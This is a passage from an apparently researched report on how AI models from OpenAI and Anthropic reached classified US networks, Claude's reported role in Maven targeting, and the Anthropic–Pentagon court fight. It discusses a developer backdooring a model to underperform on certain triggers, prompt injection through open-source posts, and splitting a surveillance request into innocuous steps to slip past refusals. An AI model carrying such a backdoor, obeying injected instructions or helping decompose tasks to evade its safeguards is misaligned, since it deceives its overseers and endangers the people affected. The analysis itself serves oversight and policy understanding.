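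Accreditation also delays products that contain no AI model, so the 2024 gap between a running product and an approved one was not specific to AI. In October 2026 Microsoft began selling Azure Enclave, a tool for setting up isolated sections within its clouds, while the tool's accreditation for IL6 and under ICD 503 was still in progress, according to MeriTalk's *Microsoft Launches Azure Enclave for Sensitive Government Cloud Workloads*.

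### OpenAI's models in the classified clouds in 2026

GPT-5.2 is the newest OpenAI model that Microsoft has publicly announced for secret and top secret work. Microsoft's *Azure Government* blog listed no later one as of 10 September 2026. Microsoft's *Advancing trusted AI innovation with Agents and new Azure OpenAI models* (2026) announced GPT-5.6 for the unclassified government cloud on 9 September but did not mention the classified clouds. The company's overview from late October offers Azure OpenAI at both classified levels without naming a model, so Microsoft may have added a newer one without announcing it.

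Microsoft is no longer the only route to these customers. In March 2026, OpenAI agreed to sell its models for classified work through Amazon's cloud, according to CNA's *OpenAI to sell AI to US agencies through Amazon cloud unit*. That May, the Department of Defense announced agreements with eight companies, including Microsoft. DefenseScoop could not establish at the time whether all eight had full authorization (*DOD expands classified AI work with 8 companies excluding Anthropic*, 2026), though Microsoft's OpenAI service had been approved since early 2025.

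GPT-5.2 reached the classified clouds 35 days after its public release, but a model that arrives quickly can still become old. Microsoft (2026) made GPT-6.2 Astra generally available to commercial customers on 17 November 2026. If GPT-5.2 was still the newest model in the secret and top secret clouds that day, their users were using a model OpenAI had released 341 days earlier.

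## Claude on classified networks through Amazon and Palantir

Anthropic had no cloud of its own, so it made Claude available on classified networks through Amazon and through Palantir, a data-analysis company that sells to intelligence agencies and armed forces. Microsoft could put GPT-4 on a top secret network itself because it already ran a cloud there and sold OpenAI's models through it.

### What each company supplied

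On 7 November 2024, Anthropic and Palantir announced that US intelligence and defence agencies could use the Claude 3 and 3.5 models inside Palantir's AI Platform (AIP), software that connects language models to a customer's own data. Anthropic supplied the models, and Amazon's AWS supplied the computing and SageMaker, a service that runs models for other software. Palantir supplied AIP and the IL6 (secret-level) environment where the system ran.

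Palantir and AWS both held DISA's authorization for IL6. Anthropic, which supplied only a software component, did not need its own. The companies did not say which agencies had authorized the system for secret work.

Axios' *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI* (2024) noted that firms already skilled in government contracting had an advantage as agencies rushed to adopt AI. Palantir also had military users for its software. Albon's *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (2024) reported that in May 2024 the company won a five-year contract to extend its military data platform, the Maven Smart System, to thousands of people at five combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US operations.

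Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, promoted the arrangement by citing an American insurer that had built 78 AI agents with AIP and Claude and cut an underwriting process from two weeks to three hours. He said Palantir was now offering the government the same advantage. The companies were therefore advertising agents for classified networks from the beginning. They described the IL6 environment as strict security for the customer's work, not as a limit on Claude.

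Anthropic's chief executive later wrote, in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), that Anthropic was the first frontier AI company to deploy its models on the government's classified networks. Microsoft had installed GPT-4 six months before the Palantir announcement, so this is true only if that deployment counts as Microsoft's and not OpenAI's. Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), from its lawsuit against the government, calls Claude "reportedly" the only frontier model on the Department of Defense's classified systems. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported that Emil Michael, the Department's technology chief, agreed that the Department had been "solely reliant on one model". Yet DISA had authorized Microsoft's OpenAI service for secret work in February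 2025. Both sides may have meant that Claude was the only such model in wide use.

Agencies no longer need Palantir to run Claude on a classified network. According to *Claude for government*, a web page from autumn 2026, Anthropic offers special government models through Amazon's Bedrock service in the AWS Secret and Top Secret regions. At the time, Anthropic's own government application was still in a pilot for classified work. The page also says that AWS authorizes each Claude model separately in its unclassified government cloud, so agencies may have to wait for AWS to approve a new model there even when Anthropic needs no approval of its own.

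### Claude Gov

In June 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models built for US national security customers and based on their feedback. It said the models refused less often when handling classified information, better understood intelligence and defence documents, were more proficient in languages and dialects that matter to national security, and were better at interpreting cybersecurity data. It also said agencies "at the highest level of U.S. national security" were already using them. According to Washington Technology's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus*, a person familiar with the product said it could work in top secret environments. Anthropic's later offer of Claude in the Top Secret regions supports this.

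The change in refusals makes sense for a sealed network. A document marked "secret" is probably a leak if it appears on the open internet, so a model has some reason to be wary of it. Such documents are ordinary paperwork on SIPRNet, and a model that declined to summarize them would be of little use there. PPC Land, a trade news site that summarized Anthropic's complaint, reported that the government models also refused requests about military operations and threat analysis less often. Those requests need not involve classified text, so this wider change affects which tasks the models will help with as well as which documents they will read.

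Anthropic said Claude Gov had undergone "the same rigorous safety testing" as its other models, but the announcement doesn't name the tests or include any scores. Two models can get different results on the same tests, and a model that its developer has changed to refuse less should differ on at least some of them. The announcement also doesn't mention any test of Claude Gov connected to the databases and software it would use inside an agency, where its mistakes would matter most.

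Anthropic limited access to Claude Gov to people who work in classified environments. The data alone usually determines where a model runs, but in this small exception the developer tied a particular model to a kind of network. Anthropic gave no reason. It may have had no other customers for the product, or it may have wanted to keep a more permissive model away from the public. The second reason would be a precaution against misuse by people, and would not imply that Anthropic feared what Claude might do by itself.

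### The exceptions to the usage policy

In the summer of 2024, when Anthropic listed two Claude 3 models in Amazon's software marketplace for the intelligence agencies, it also announced contractual exceptions to its usage policy for selected agencies. The exceptions allowed these agencies to use Claude for legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis, such as identifying covert influence campaigns or giving early warning of military activity. Anthropic still banned them from using Claude for disinformation, censorship, malicious cyber operations and the design or use of weapons.

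Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* (2026), a help page dated 16 March, lists what the company considers before granting an exception: the agency's legal authority, the model's suitability for the task, and the safeguards against misuse and mistakes. The company also considers how much independent and democratic oversight the agency is under and whether it is willing to keep talking to Anthropic. Domestic surveillance is among the uses that remain prohibited.

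The exceptions apply only to models at AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2), a rating in Anthropic's policy for managing dangerous capabilities. In the original version of that policy, the next level, ASL-3, covered models that substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or show early signs of autonomy. The ASL-2 limit is closer to containment than anything in the government's rules for classified networks, because it depends on what the model can do. But Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under the stricter ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, two weeks before it announced Claude Gov. An agency that wanted Anthropic's best model would soon have needed different terms or an updated condition.

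The published exceptions do not match the uses that Anthropic has acknowledged. Amodei wrote in February 2026 that the Department and other agencies used Claude for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. He named only two uses that Anthropic's contracts with the Department had never included, mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and said the company had never objected to a particular military operation. In a Reuters account of the lawsuit, Sriram reported that Anthropic said it had loosened many of its standard restrictions for national security work. The Department's contracts therefore probably allowed much more than the help page describes. The two remaining limits led to the breakdown between Anthropic and the Department in early 2026.

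Anthropic's *Usage Policy* prohibits ordinary customers from using Claude for battlefield management or to build or operate targeting software. Anthropic's usual monitoring does not cover a closed IL6 environment, so enforcement there depends on the model's trained refusals and on what the host and the customer choose to monitor.

### Claude's place in Maven

Maven was the most important system that Claude was connected to. Project Maven began in the 2010s to help military analysts sort through huge amounts of video. Google worked on it until 2018, when it withdrew after employees protested, and Palantir took over. By October 2026 the platform combined drone video, satellite imagery, troop records and supply data, and had unclassified, secret and top secret versions, according to The Vanguard USA's *Marine Corps expands Maven Smart System to all echelons*, which relayed reporting by DefenseScoop.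 The Department had raised the ceiling of its Maven contract to nearly $1.3 billion.

*AI in Iran* (2026), by the defence research firm Forecast International, describes Maven as a collection of modules whose three main functions are generating targets, matching weapons to them and assessing damage. Some modules are AI models built for one task, such as finding objects in satellite images, and others are conventional software. The firm acknowledges that its description of Maven's structure is partly speculative. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) gives the same description, but it shares much of its text with the first article, so it is not independent confirmation.

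Both articles rely on Shashank Joshi of The Economist for their account of how US forces select targets. A commander asks for options. Intelligence staff build a database of thousands of possible targets and a list of places, such as schools, that forces must not strike. A specialist matches targets with available munitions, and a lawyer advises the commander on the likely consequences. Planners then turn the database into a war plan, and operations staff use the plan to write orders for air missions. Maven shortens some of these steps, but Department policy still requires people to select every target.

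In this account, Claude was added to Maven late, to coordinate its other modules, and saved the operator some manual work. It did not detect objects in images or recommend targets directly. Much of Maven's underlying software predates large language models, which supports the account's conclusion that Maven could have run without Claude.

Other accounts give Claude a larger role. Sources told the BBC that analysts used Maven to organize satellite images and drone footage, then fed the data into Claude and other language models for tasks such as identifying potential targets. A person who had seen a Palantir demonstration said officials also often used the technology to write one-page briefs for their superiors. MyJoyOnline carried the BBC's story as *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*.

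The accounts may describe the same work in different words. If an object detector marks forty vehicles in an image and Claude combines the marks with intercepted messages to list likely launch sites, one observer could call Claude an interface and another could say it identified targets. It matters more whether a person checks the list against the original evidence, and none of the accounts establishes how often people did.

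### Reported use in the Iran campaign

The United States and Israel began striking Iran on 28 February 2026, the day after the Department ordered a six-month phase-out of Anthropic's products. In Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026), Cameron Stanley, the Department's chief digital and AI officer, said it would take more than a month to begin the transition from the Anthropic products that forces were using in operations in Iran. Bloomberg paraphrased his remark about Iran, and Stanley did not say how forces used the products there.

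The details come from press reports, mostly with unnamed sources. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used Claude for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios". Three people familiar with Maven told The Washington Post that it was helping to find and prioritize targets in real time. US forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign in Iran. Two of the three people said that most parts of the military used Claude with Maven every day, according to The News International's version of the story, *Anthropic’s AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026).

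The Post's sources said that Maven, which had Claude embedded in it, did the targeting work. Some outlets that repeated the story did not keep this distinction. Hvylya, for example, described a system "powered by" Claude that suggested and ranked targets and gave their coordinates. The reports are good evidence that Claude was part of the targeting system during the campaign, but weak evidence of which tasks it performed. Earlier reports that the Department had used Anthropic's tools to plan the capture of the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro are also weak evidence of which tasks those tools performed.

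Accounts also differ on when Claude left Maven. Michael told reporters on 10 September that all the Maven work had moved to other models "months ago", and that about 90 percent of the Department's classified work overall had moved. The BBC's sources said the Department was still using Claude in operations against Iran in late September. Both could be right if those operations used Claude outside Maven, in the remaining 10 percent. On 5 October the Department told the BBC that it "has ceased the use of Anthropic products". Six days later, Sankar said on television that the replacement was complete (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*).

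### How an isolated model can affect a war

A model in Maven can affect events outside its network without internet access. For example, it can influence a strike if an officer reads its summary and acts on it.

Sankar describes targeting as a process and rejects the idea that AI picks targets. He said that planning 1,000 strikes in one day once took 50 people two weeks, and that one person can now do it in four hours. Assuming a 40-hour week, that is a drop from four hours of work per strike to 14.4 seconds. Lawyers and commanders may spend more time on later reviews that Sankar did not count, but a person with 14 seconds per strike can't do much more than accept or reject what the software presents. Craig Jones, who studies the role of military lawyers, raised a similar concern in March, saying that AI was recommending targets faster than "the speed of thought", according to Fortune (2026).

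Outside material also reaches the isolated system. Forecast International says that Maven compares classified data with open sources, which might include social media posts about enemy movements. A transfer system can scan these posts for malicious code as they enter the secret network, but it cannot reliably tell whether an adversary wrote one to mislead the analyst or to give hidden instructions to a language model. There is no public evidence that this has happened in Maven, but the air gap alone would not prevent it.

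A model's access to data and tools also seems to depend little on whether it is isolated. In September 2026, an official who used GenAI.mil, the Department's platform for unclassified work, complained to DefenseScoop that users could not build agents with it or connect it to an email inbox. By then, Claude had been in the military's main intelligence platform for many months, on networks with far more sensitive data. Palantir and the Department have not published the permissions they gave it there.

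A strike on the first day of the Iran campaign hit a girls' school in Minab and killed at least 175 people, according to Forecast International. The Department's preliminary investigation found that the Defense Intelligence Agency's data still listed the building as part of a neighbouring military base, although a fence had separated the two for about a decade. Bloomberg later reported that some Central Command staff had relied too heavily on Maven's AI. Sankar disputed this and thought human error more likely, but deferred to the final report, according to Clubic's *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*. No public evidence shows that Claude contributed to the mistake. Amodei told Bloomberg he did not know whether the military had used his company's tools in the strike, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts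 Reveal*.

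## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, and what the court found about access

The Department of Defense demanded that Anthropic drop the two exclusions in its contracts: mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. When Anthropic refused in February 2026, the Department designated it a supply-chain risk, a finding that a supplier could endanger national security systems. Officials said Anthropic might interfere with Claude during a military operation, so the lawsuits that followed produced sworn evidence about what a developer can still do to a model on a network the developer can't access.

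The fullest public account of the dispute is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. In it, Judge Rita Lin ruled largely for Anthropic. A second court later ruled for the Pentagon under a different law.

### From negotiation to designation

Before autumn 2025, the two exclusions caused little trouble. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the Department awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn, the two sides discussed putting Claude on the unclassified platform GenAI.mil. The Department asked Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and to let the Department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept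 the two exclusions.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Emil Michael, the Department's technology chief, exchanged emails and draft clauses from December to early March. Anthropic's reasons were partly technical, as it thought Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the possible consequences of a mistake. On surveillance, it argued that AI allows uses that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Amodei offered several times to help the Department move to another supplier.

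Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of Defense, met Amodei on 24 February. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers would never hold a veto over the Department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

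At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline had passed, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Department and others. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic. Michael's four-page memorandum justifying the designation is dated the following Monday, 2 March. Hegseth signed the formal determinations on 3 March, and on 5 March the Department's chief information officer ordered its components to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, by 1 September.

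Hegseth had relied on two procurement laws for the designations, and Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. In California, Judge Lin suspended the President's order, Hegseth's directive and one of the designations on 26 March, but left the Department free to change suppliers lawfully. In Washington, the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit refused on 8 April to suspend the other designation. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the court weighed a limited financial risk to one company against judges managing the Department's supply of AI during a war. The Department could therefore keep removing Claude while both cases continued.

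### Each side's case

The Department had a serious argument even if Anthropic could not control its models remotely. Commanders need to know before an operation what their tools will do, which is harder when a supplier decides which lawful tasks its model may perform. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the Department's position, made this argument after the August ruling in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026). He accepted that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but thought the judge had given too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier of essential AI keeps control over lawful military uses.

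Michael also cited a meeting on 4 December at which, he said, Anthropic's leaders told the Department it would have to call them in real time for permission to depart from one of the exclusions. He added that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation while talking to one of the Department's software suppliers.

Judge Lin found neither incident persuasive. The phone call was part of an offer to relax a restriction, and she saw no evidence that Anthropic had asked for any other role in operational decisions. Michael identified nothing Anthropic had done to stop the use in the operation, and Amodei had told the Department before the designation that the company had no objection. Still, a commander could reasonably dislike a rule that requires a call to a software company during an attack, even if the company presents the call as a concession.

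In its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), Anthropic accepts that the Department may choose its contractors and negotiate its own terms. The company objected to being punished under a law against hostile saboteurs for positions it had taken openly. Its restrictions had been in the contracts for two years, and in that time its government customers had praised Claude. A saboteur would be unlikely to put its product's limits in writing and then offer to help install a replacement, as Anthropic did.

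On 27 August Judge Lin granted summary judgment, which allows a court to rule without a trial when the key facts are undisputed. She held that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for protected speech, had given it no chance to respond before acting, and had misapplied a law about covert sabotage to a contract dispute. Anthropic lost only its claim that the President had exceeded his powers and some claims against agencies that had taken no final action.

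### Whether Anthropic could see, change or switch off Claude

Michael warned in his memorandum that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". In a sworn declaration of 17 March, he said the company's leaders were reasonably likely to do so. Anthropic responded with declarations from its chief science officer and from Thiyagu Ramasamy, its head of public sector business.

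According to these declarations, Anthropic gives a finished model to the Department or one of its main contractors and has no further part in deploying it. The cloud provider and the Department then test the model with prompts that imitate real work, and compare its answers with earlier baselines and with human responses. Anthropic does not run or supervise the tests, although it responds to the Department's feedback.

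Once Claude Gov is installed, Anthropic can't read the Department's prompts. The system includes a monitor that gives prompts a risk score, but Anthropic can't see the scores, and the monitor can't block or change an answer. The model doesn't change on its own, and Anthropic can't alter it or shut it down. To change its behaviour, the company would have to train a new model, which the Department would then test and approve.

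| Action by the developer | Model on the developer's own servers | Claude on the Department's systems |
|---|---|---|
| Read users' prompts | Possible | Not possible |
| Block a request as it arrives | Possible | Not possible |
| Change the model | Possible at any time | Only through a new model that the Department tests and approves |
| Switch the model off | Possible | Not possible |
| Train refusals into the model before delivery | Possible | Possible |

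These statements deserve some suspicion because Anthropic's staff made them in a lawsuit the company wanted to win. But the government controlled the networks and had a strong incentive to contradict them. Michael told the court that the Department was auditing its existing Anthropic technology for malicious or unintended intrusions, and the government never claimed that the audit had found any. The government also dropped its central allegation, that Anthropic could interfere during an operation, which is better evidence than Anthropic's sworn denial. Michael no longer made that claim in his second declaration, a week after the first, and the government later wrote that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern".

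Judge Lin concluded that Anthropic "undisputedly lacks" backdoor access. She based this on what the two sides contested and conceded, and neither the court nor an independent expert inspected the installation. The finding also depends on how the Department runs Claude. If another agency used a model on servers that the developer operates, the developer could do most of the things in the middle column of the table, even if the contract called the product a government version.

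Michael also warned in his memorandum of "drift", meaning that Claude might degrade as Anthropic introduced new data. New data could not degrade a copy with fixed weights. Such a copy may become less useful as it becomes outdated, but the Department could detect this by repeating its tests.

### The fear of a poisoned update

The government then shifted its argument to the period before delivery, the one stage that Anthropic still controlled. It said that Anthropic might secretly change a future model to make it follow the company's moral and policy judgments, and called this "model poisoning".

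An air gap gives little protection against a model altered by its developer, because the Department itself would bring it in through the approved route. In principle, a developer could train a model to behave normally until a prompt mentions, say, a particular kind of weapon, and then to give subtly worse answers. A scan for malicious code would miss the change, and tests would reveal it only if a tester used such a prompt and noticed the drop in quality.

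Judge Lin answered that the Department tests each model for its intended uses, and that the government had offered no evidence that these tests were inadequate. This settles the legal point, because the government had to support its claim. It does not show that the tests would catch a carefully hidden change, and the judge had no evidence of how often they succeed.

Judge Lin also relied on the government's concession that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, meaning one whose inner workings don't reveal why it gives an answer. The concession weakens the Department's case against Anthropic in particular, because any developer that delivers a file of weights could hide something in it, including the companies that would replace Anthropic. That left the Department's claim that it could not trust Anthropic, and she found that this distrust came mainly from the company's public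 criticism.

The Department could have guarded against a poisoned update by keeping the version it had already tested and refusing new ones. The model would have become outdated, but nobody could have altered it from outside. The law required Hegseth to determine that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available, and to explain to Congress which measures he had considered. Judge Lin found that he had offered only boilerplate and discussed no alternatives. The Department's regulations also call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael supplied it instead, while he was negotiating the contract with Anthropic.

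### What the developer gives up

The isolation that protects the Department from Anthropic also prevents Anthropic from checking how the Department uses Claude. The company told the court that its usage policy for the Department is purely contractual and that it can't enforce the policy by technical means. The two exclusions at the centre of the dispute therefore depended largely on whether the Department chose to obey them.

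Suppose an office used Claude to combine the purchases, movements and messages of millions of Americans. If Claude were running on Anthropic's own servers, the company might notice the pattern in the prompts and close the account, but it would see none of this activity on the Department's network. Claude's training might lead it to refuse a blunt request for mass surveillance. However, an analyst could divide the work into steps that look ordinary one at a time, such as matching two lists of addresses. The monitor's risk scores might show a problem, but someone inside the network would have to read them and be willing to act.

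A developer in this position can ask its customer or business partners what is happening, wait for a news report or a whistleblower, and withhold its next model if it dislikes what it learns. The executive's remark about the military operation appears to have been such a question. The administrative record does not establish whether the executive was worried about the law, ethics or Claude's ability to do the work, but the Department then cited the question as a reason to distrust the company. If other developers expect the same reaction, they may stop asking and lose one of the few checks they have left.

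Hegseth's word "veto" is therefore misleading as a description of Anthropic's technical power. The Department's objection to the terms was still reasonable, because officials who respect contracts would have to follow those terms, and their lawyers might stop an operation that came close to one of the exclusions. That is a good reason to choose another supplier, which Anthropic agreed the Department was entitled to do.

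The dispute also bears on the purpose of the barrier around the network. The Department feared that Anthropic would reach in or send in a corrupted model, so it saw the supplier as a potential attacker to keep out. It also worried that Claude would refuse to act or would fail, and its remedy was to remove Claude rather than restrict what the model could reach. Anthropic cited the model's own unreliability as a reason to limit the tasks people gave Claude. Neither side proposed using the air gap to contain the model.

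### The government's mixed conduct

Judge Lin thought the government's behaviour contradicted its claim to see Anthropic as a danger. Three days before the announcement, Hegseth had raised the possibility of forcing the company to supply Claude on the grounds that it was essential to national security. The Department then kept using Claude for months, including during the campaign against Iran. In September, Vincent reported that officials expected to finish moving classified work to other suppliers by October, about a month after the 180 days ran out.

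Both facts are less damaging than they first appear. A military can depend on a supplier it distrusts, and the dependence makes the distrust more worrying. The installed copy of Claude was fixed and tested, so keeping it was safer than accepting a new model from the same company. A gradual phase-out therefore fits the later argument about poisoned updates fairly well, but it fits badly with the original argument that Anthropic could shut Claude off mid-operation. If the Department believed that, it had a strong reason not to rely on Claude in a war.

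On 4 March, one day after Hegseth signed the determination, Michael sent Amodei revised contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The email is hard to reconcile with the government's later statement to the court that it feared secret changes to the model regardless of its contractual rights. A signed contract would not have removed that fear, so an official who held it had little reason to be close to a deal.

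Officials also wanted Mythos, a new Anthropic model with advanced cybersecurity abilities. The company briefed several agencies on it before 7 April, when it announced a programme to use the model for cyber defence. It later gave government partners access. On 17 April, Amodei discussed possible collaboration with senior White House officials. According to news reports cited in Judge Lin's order, the Office of Management and Budget was preparing rules for agencies to use Mythos, and the National Security Agency (NSA) and NASA had begun deploying it.

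The NSA is part of the Department of Defense, so if the reports are right, one part of the Department was adopting an Anthropic model while the rest had orders to remove the company's models. The order does not describe the network on which the NSA ran Mythos or what the agency used it for. A government might use a distrusted supplier's product for one valuable task, under close monitoring, and still keep it out of weapons planning. But the government submitted no evidence to explain the apparent contradiction. In October, 17 former national security officials cited the Pentagon's continued interest in Mythos as a sign of what the government could lose by excluding Anthropic, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

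### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation, two to one. The two courts applied different definitions of a supply-chain risk. The law before Judge Lin concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage or otherwise subvert a system, while the D.C. Circuit applied the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which covers "any person" who might sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation.

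Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model to refuse tasks. The majority read the law as concerning what a supplier does to a product's function, regardless of motive, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Katsas considered manipulation in this sense a "certainty", according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), though he had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions". The majority also rejected the retaliation claim, concluding that the designation stemmed from Anthropic's refusal to accept contract terms and not from its speech, a holding summarized in the headline of Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026).

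ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had "no quarrel" with the conclusions of the California case. The finding that Anthropic has no access to installed models therefore still stands, but it matters much less under the 2018 law. Katsas wrote that the Department reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work that the Department considered necessary and permitted by contract. Anthropic would do that during training, before the model is installed on an air-gapped network. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao, who joined the majority, had called the model "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Judge Lin had cited the same opacity to show that Anthropic was no different from its competitors.

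Frontier developers commonly train their models to refuse some requests, so the majority's reading of "manipulate" could apply to Anthropic's competitors too. To exclude a company, the Department would still have to find that doing so was necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure would work. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a contractor that enforces its restrictions in an "honest and upfront" way does not pose the kind of risk the law describes (Formosa Deportiva, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words indicate which threats it had in mind. The majority's best answer is that Congress wrote "any person" into the 2018 law when an older statute using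 the word "adversary" was already in force.

The 17 former officials warned that developers will have less reason to build safeguards if the Department can blacklist a company over any safeguard it dislikes. This concern applies especially to isolated networks, where trained refusals are the only safeguard a developer can be sure of delivering with the model.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The administration opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026),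 thought the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The petition was still pending on 20 November. At that point the Department could still exclude Claude from its own systems and from its contractors' defence work, but the ruling did not bar other federal agencies from using it.

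## OpenAI's two routes: weights at Los Alamos and a classified cloud with its own safeguards

Once the Department of Defense had installed Claude, Anthropic could no longer see how anyone used it. In February 2026 OpenAI claimed to have solved that problem, saying it would supply its models to the Department's classified networks and keep running its own safeguards there. Under a different arrangement made a year earlier, Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico received the weights of an OpenAI model, which it runs on its own supercomputer.

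### A reasoning model at a weapons laboratory

Los Alamos designs and maintains nuclear weapons for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the US Department of Energy. On 30 January 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that it would install OpenAI's newest reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, on the Venado supercomputer. The laboratory would also move Venado to a classified network and share the machine with the two other weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. In *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025), published the same day, OpenAI promised "o1 or another o-series model" and said it would work with Microsoft on the deployment.

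The model turned out to be o3, which OpenAI released to the public on 16 April 2025. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced on 28 August that Venado was running it. NNSA (2025), the lab's parent agency, referred more loosely to "o-series reasoning models" in its release that day, so Venado may have had more than one.

None of these announcements describes how the weights reached the machine. Joshua Keating, who visited Los Alamos in January 2026 for Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, reported that an OpenAI representative arrived in May 2025 with armed guards, carrying the weights in locked metal briefcases. Keating did not say who told him this, though he interviewed several of the officials responsible for Venado and AI at the laboratory. The method is plausible, since even a very large model fits on a few portable drives.

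The armed guards are the first sign in these deployments of a precaution meant to protect the model. Nobody has suggested that o3's weights were a government secret, so the briefcases were probably meant to protect OpenAI's property from theft. But armed guards are normal at a nuclear weapons site, and Keating did not say whether OpenAI or the laboratory had asked for them.

The date of Venado's move to the classified network is less clear. On 1 May 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Venado's yearlong voyage powers vital AI science* (2025) described the machine "as it moves". The August announcement put the move "earlier this year" and before work with o3 began. According to Vox, the move happened in August, after scientists had used the system for many kinds of research. Staff may have begun the move in the spring and finished connecting and approving the machine by August, but no source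 confirms this. o3 was running on the classified network no more than 134 days after its public release, compared with 415 days for GPT-4 in Microsoft's top secret cloud. Los Alamos already had a machine with suitable chips, so nobody had to build one.

If Vox has the order right, the laboratory first used o3 on a less restricted network and isolated it when scientists wanted to use it on weapons data. The model would have been the same before and after the move, so the data would have been the reason for it. If the laboratory's account of the order is right, the evidence is weaker but still suggests that the data was the reason. Mark Chadwick, an associate director, said in the laboratory's article of 1 May that it had always planned to put Venado on the secure network. Venado opened in April 2024, nine months before the agreement with OpenAI. Chadwick also said the move happened so quickly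 because of the pace of innovation in AI. The laboratory apparently moved the machine sooner so that it could use AI on secret work.

The move cut off several unclassified research projects on Venado, Vox reported, which is one reason the laboratory ordered two more supercomputers. One of them, Mission, will work only on classified problems and should be running in 2027, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. The other, Vision, is for more open science. The order for Vision is some evidence that the laboratory did not want to keep AI models away from the outside world.

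### What the scientists do with it

The laboratory says Venado's uses include research on plutonium ageing and on safeguards against biological threats. The larger purpose is to keep nuclear weapons reliable without exploding any. The United States conducted more than 1,000 nuclear tests between 1945 and 1992, and scientists now combine the records of those tests with computer simulations. Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing at Los Alamos, told Keating that they can "take a weapon and give it the disease that we want" and then simulate the explosion in a thousand ways. That work uses simulation programs as well as AI models, and Keating did not distinguish o3's contribution from that of the simulation programs.

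Scientists at the three laboratories use o3 from their desktop computers much as other people use ChatGPT. Grider said that demand was overwhelming and that he was surprised "how fast people became dependent on it". The model has access to some of the country's most sensitive weapons data, according to Vox, but it can't directly reach the whole archive, because Los Alamos keeps some nuclear data on magnetic tapes in a robotic library instead of on an accessible network. The laboratory has this extra barrier because the tapes are sensitive, but it would also limit what a misbehaving model could read.

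Neither organization has published a list of o3's permissions. A model that only answers typed questions can mislead a scientist, but one that can start simulations, edit their code and write results into a shared database could spread an error through many calculations before anyone noticed. The officials Keating met wanted AI to do more. Earl Lawrence, chief scientist of the laboratory's National Security AI Office, was excited by the idea of AI moving out of the "computational world" and working with experimental facilities.

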